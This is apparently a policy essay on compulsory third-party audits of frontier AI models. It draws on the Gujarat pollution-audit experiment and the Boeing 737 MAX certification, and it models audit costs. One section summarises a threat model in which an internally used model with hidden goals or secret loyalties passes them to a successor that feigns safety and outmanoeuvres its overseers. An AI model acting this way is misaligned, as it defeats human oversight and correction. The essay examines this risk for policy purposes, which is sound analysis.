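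Supporters also object to developers judging their own work. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (reported in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Developers can fairly reply that nobody understands their models better. Ziosi and colleagues accept this in their Carnegie Endowment report and would let companies design their own risk practices, with government bodies verifying the results. The two sides disagree about who should design the tests, but both want someone other than the developer to check the results.

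A developer that misjudges a risk may be unable to pay for the harm. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the value of Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion. If a company of that size caused $100 billion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most $32 billion, and other people would bear the remaining $68 billion. An owner who weighs only the company's losses will therefore take risks that the public wouldn't. Lawmakers could make developers liable for harm instead of requiring outside access, and that may work well for ordinary accidents. It works badly for a disaster that causes more damage than the company is worth, because the company can't pay for all of it.

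Warner told the Senate, in remarks Axios obtained in advance (*Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026), that the worst national security failures often happen when people recognise a threat but don't act until after a crisis. The earlier cases fit this fairly well, since most of the official interventions came after the harm. This is a good argument for early outside review, but it doesn't settle how much power the reviewer should have.

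### Who picks and pays the examiner

The best experimental evidence on compulsory audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which made polluting plants hire private auditors every year to measure their emissions, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 plants over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

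About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team later repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, the auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

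The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also far easier than testing a model for sabotage, and someone auditing a model can make honest mistakes that no payment scheme would prevent. But the Gujarat audits were already compulsory when they failed, so the study is strong evidence that making an audit compulsory isn't enough by itself.

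The EU code and Anthropic's draft both let the developer deal directly with its evaluator. Anthropic's draft would let the developer pay the evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That rule wouldn't have helped much in Gujarat, where an auditor who reported unfavorable results could still expect to lose next year's contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Stanciuc that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A regulator could copy the Gujarat experiment by collecting fees from all large developers, assigning evaluators from a qualified pool and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

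Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a company do the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new airliner, and it could have refused to certify this one. To save time, it authorised some Boeing employees, who were still paid by Boeing, to approve parts of the design on its behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the amount the software could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about the change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the training documents. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights within five months, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people.

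In a 2020 report, the House transportation committee found that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known of safety concerns and hadn't passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied had felt undue pressure at work. An international panel of aviation regulators had already concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly. Congress then gave the FAA more control over who could act on its behalf and made it illegal to interfere with those people.

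Delegating safety checks to manufacturers can be reasonable. Airliners remained extremely safe through decades of it, and the FAA could never have employed enough engineers to check every part. The dangerous change at Boeing was one that nobody re-examined. Frontier models change far more often than airliners, so their examiners would need to know promptly about new permissions, tools and training.

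The crashes also show how an official approval can mislead people. Airlines and foreign regulators relied on the FAA's certificate, and some would have asked harder questions without it. The same effect inside an AI company could cancel most of the benefit of an outside review. If a developer's staff would normally catch half of all serious flaws, but catch only 30% because they expect an outsider to check the model, the outsider has to catch almost 30% of the rest just to bring the total back to half. Examiners could reduce this danger by stating in their reports what they didn't check, and keeping the developer fully liable after a pass would also reduce it.

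### Delay, secrets and scarce examiners

Opponents in Washington worry most about losing speed. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", as Solender reported, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. On the day the companies signed the White House accord, Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

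A review delays a model's release only if it lasts longer than the steps the developer would take anyway. Claude Mythos Preview spent 42 days in internal use before its limited release on 7 April. If that release had counted as putting the model on the market, Warner's July bill would have required access from 17 March, 21 days before the release. Anthropic's staff had used the model for three weeks by then, and the examiners could have worked alongside them without delaying the release. A 45-day period would have begun on 21 February, three days before the first internal use. That would probably have delayed the release by at least three days, and by much longer if the examiners had needed a finished model.

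Companies have a stronger argument about protecting secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told ArcaMax that the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that became the FRONTIER Act could put trade secrets at risk, though his group supported other parts of the draft. Warner's July bill carries a bigger risk because developers would have to make their weights available to a government agency, giving thieves another target. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers to provide access on their own computers instead of handing over a copy. Government staff would sometimes have to bring classified tests, and the developer would then need a secure room where its own employees couldn't watch.

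Finding enough examiners is harder. Ziosi and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and the EU code makes an exception for cases where nobody suitable is available. The number of people needed may be manageable. Epoch AI's projections imply that developers will train about 57 models a year above 10²⁶ operations between 2027 and 2030. A team that spent six weeks on each model could examine eight a year, so seven or eight teams could cover them all if the work were spread evenly. But the work will be uneven because rivals often release models within days of each other. Recruitment is also difficult because the few people who can do this work well can usually earn more at the developers.

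Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect compulsory audits to create a competitive market of verifiers. Steady demand should draw more people into auditing, but it could also attract the cheap and undemanding firms that Bullock fears. Congress could start by requiring audits of only the few most capable models, then extend the requirement as qualified examiners became available.

### Political misuse and large firms

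A government that can block a model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 make this a practical concern. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from the two models, citing a security concern that it didn't disclose at the time. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later, after negotiating in private.

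The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees working in the United States, so it could have disrupted internal use. The senators accepted that the danger may have been real, but they objected that nobody could predict when the government would act or on what grounds. They warned that customers might switch to Chinese models as a result.

Five senators, including Warner, concluded that Congress should pass a law with public standards, which seems right. The government already has a blunt way to stop a model, and without a new law it can keep using that power with little explanation. A statute could set the grounds for blocking a model, give the company a chance to respond, and let it appeal within days. To guard against political misuse, Anthropic's draft requires a court's approval before a model is blocked. A better compromise would let officials impose a short emergency halt that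 expires unless a judge extends it.

Smaller companies complain instead that rules suit large firms with big legal departments. Two members of the House from different parties have founded a caucus to bring small AI businesses into policymaking. An audit costs little compared with a frontier training run, and Franklin's point about research spending answers most of the rest of the complaint. The complaint is stronger for a developer that depends on one product, which could run out of money during a six-week wait that would barely affect Google. A fixed deadline for the examiner would help small companies more than an exemption, because it would protect them without leaving dangerous models unexamined.

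### Training, internal use or release

Most of the federal proposals take effect when a developer is about to release a model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that this could make matters worse. It mainly warns about a model that does AI research inside the company. If that model has goals its developer didn't intend, or is secretly loyal to a few people, it can pass those goals or that loyalty on to a more capable successor. By the time anyone proposes to release the successor, it may be able to appear safe or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it.

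Delaying a release leaves outsiders knowing less about what AI can do, denies defenders and safety researchers the newest tools, and lets a small group keep a capability that nobody else has. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public deployment unless the developer also slows its internal work.

The essay is tentative and acknowledges reasons to delay release. Holding back a model that can help with cyberattacks or bioweapons probably reduces misuse in the short term, a public model also helps rivals, and a delay might be a political step towards rules on internal use. The essay's argument is strong against holding models back for months while internal research continues at full speed, but much weaker against a three-week examination during the developer's own testing, because that needn't widen the gap.

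Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies already want examinations before internal as well as external deployment. But each possible trigger lets an examiner see different things:

| Trigger | What an examiner can check | Harm it comes in time to prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Security, monitoring plans, and who can stop the run | Theft of the weights; use of a model before safeguards exist | There is no model to test yet |
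| First internal use of a more capable model | The model, its permissions and the monitoring of its work | Misuse by staff, sabotage of research, and most later harm | Outsiders can't easily see it happen, and the model keeps changing |
| Release | The finished model and its filters | Misuse by customers | It comes too late for earlier harm, and never comes if the model stays internal |

Training is the easiest early trigger to enforce, because regulators can use computation thresholds and reports from cloud providers. An examiner could also check at this stage whether anyone except the owner can order a halt. But a regulator might approve a plan and then assume that the model had turned out as planned.

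A requirement triggered by internal use best fits a lone developer, who may never release anything, but it would also interfere most with the company's work. If Anthropic had been required to complete a two-week outside examination of Mythos first, its staff would have started using the model on 10 March instead of 24 February. A less disruptive rule would let staff start at once under tight limits, such as no access to the systems that train new models, and loosen those limits after the examiner reported. The developer would still have to say when a model was enough of an advance to require examination, so the law would need a measurable test, such as a large improvement on a fixed set of research tasks.

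A release review would still be useful, because filters and customer access create risks that don't exist inside the company. It could be short if the same examiner already knew the model.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how common dangerous flaws would have to be for a compulsory review to pay for itself. Suppose a review catches 30% of flaws that would each cause $100 billion of harm, counting only flaws that the developer would otherwise have missed and that it then fixes. Suppose also that the delay costs $170 million, roughly a month's income from a model that earns $2 billion a year. If the chance that a model has such a flaw is p, the review prevents an average of p × 0.3 × $100 billion in harm. That exceeds the cost when

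p > $170 million ÷ (0.3 × $100 billion) ≈ 0.57%

In other words, the review pays if more than about one model in 176 has a flaw of this kind.

If half of the harm comes before release, through theft or internal use, a review at release can prevent only the other half. The average benefit falls to p × $15 billion, and the break-even chance doubles to about 1.13%, or one model in 88. If the company never releases the model, a release review prevents none of the harm.

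Moving the review to first internal use would let it address the full $100 billion again. It might also cost more, because it would delay research. If the cost doubled to $340 million, the break-even chance would again be 1.13%, so on these figures the earlier review is the better choice as long as it costs less than twice as much as the later one.

The answer is sensitive to the inputs, all of which are illustrative:

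| Change to the first example | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| Half the harm comes before release | 1.13% |
| The review catches 10% of flaws instead of 30% | 1.7% |
| Both of these changes | 3.4% |
| The delay costs $1.7 billion | 5.7% |

The calculation should also include two other costs. If the review wrongly held up 5% of sound models, at $1 billion each, it would cost about $50 million more on average, and the break-even chance would rise from 0.57% to about 0.73%. Delay may also increase the danger inside the company, as *Beware delaying public deployment* argues. If it added a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the cost would rise by $100 million, which by itself would raise the break-even chance to 0.9%.

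Nobody knows the chance of such a flaw, and an estimate of one in a thousand leads to a different answer than one in twenty. But even if they agreed on the chance, the owner of a $32 billion company and the public could reach different answers. The owner can lose at most $32 billion, so the review in the first example is worth its cost to the company only if the chance is above about 1.8%. If the chance is between 0.57% and 1.8%, the review is worth having for the public, but an owner who considers only the company's interests will refuse it.
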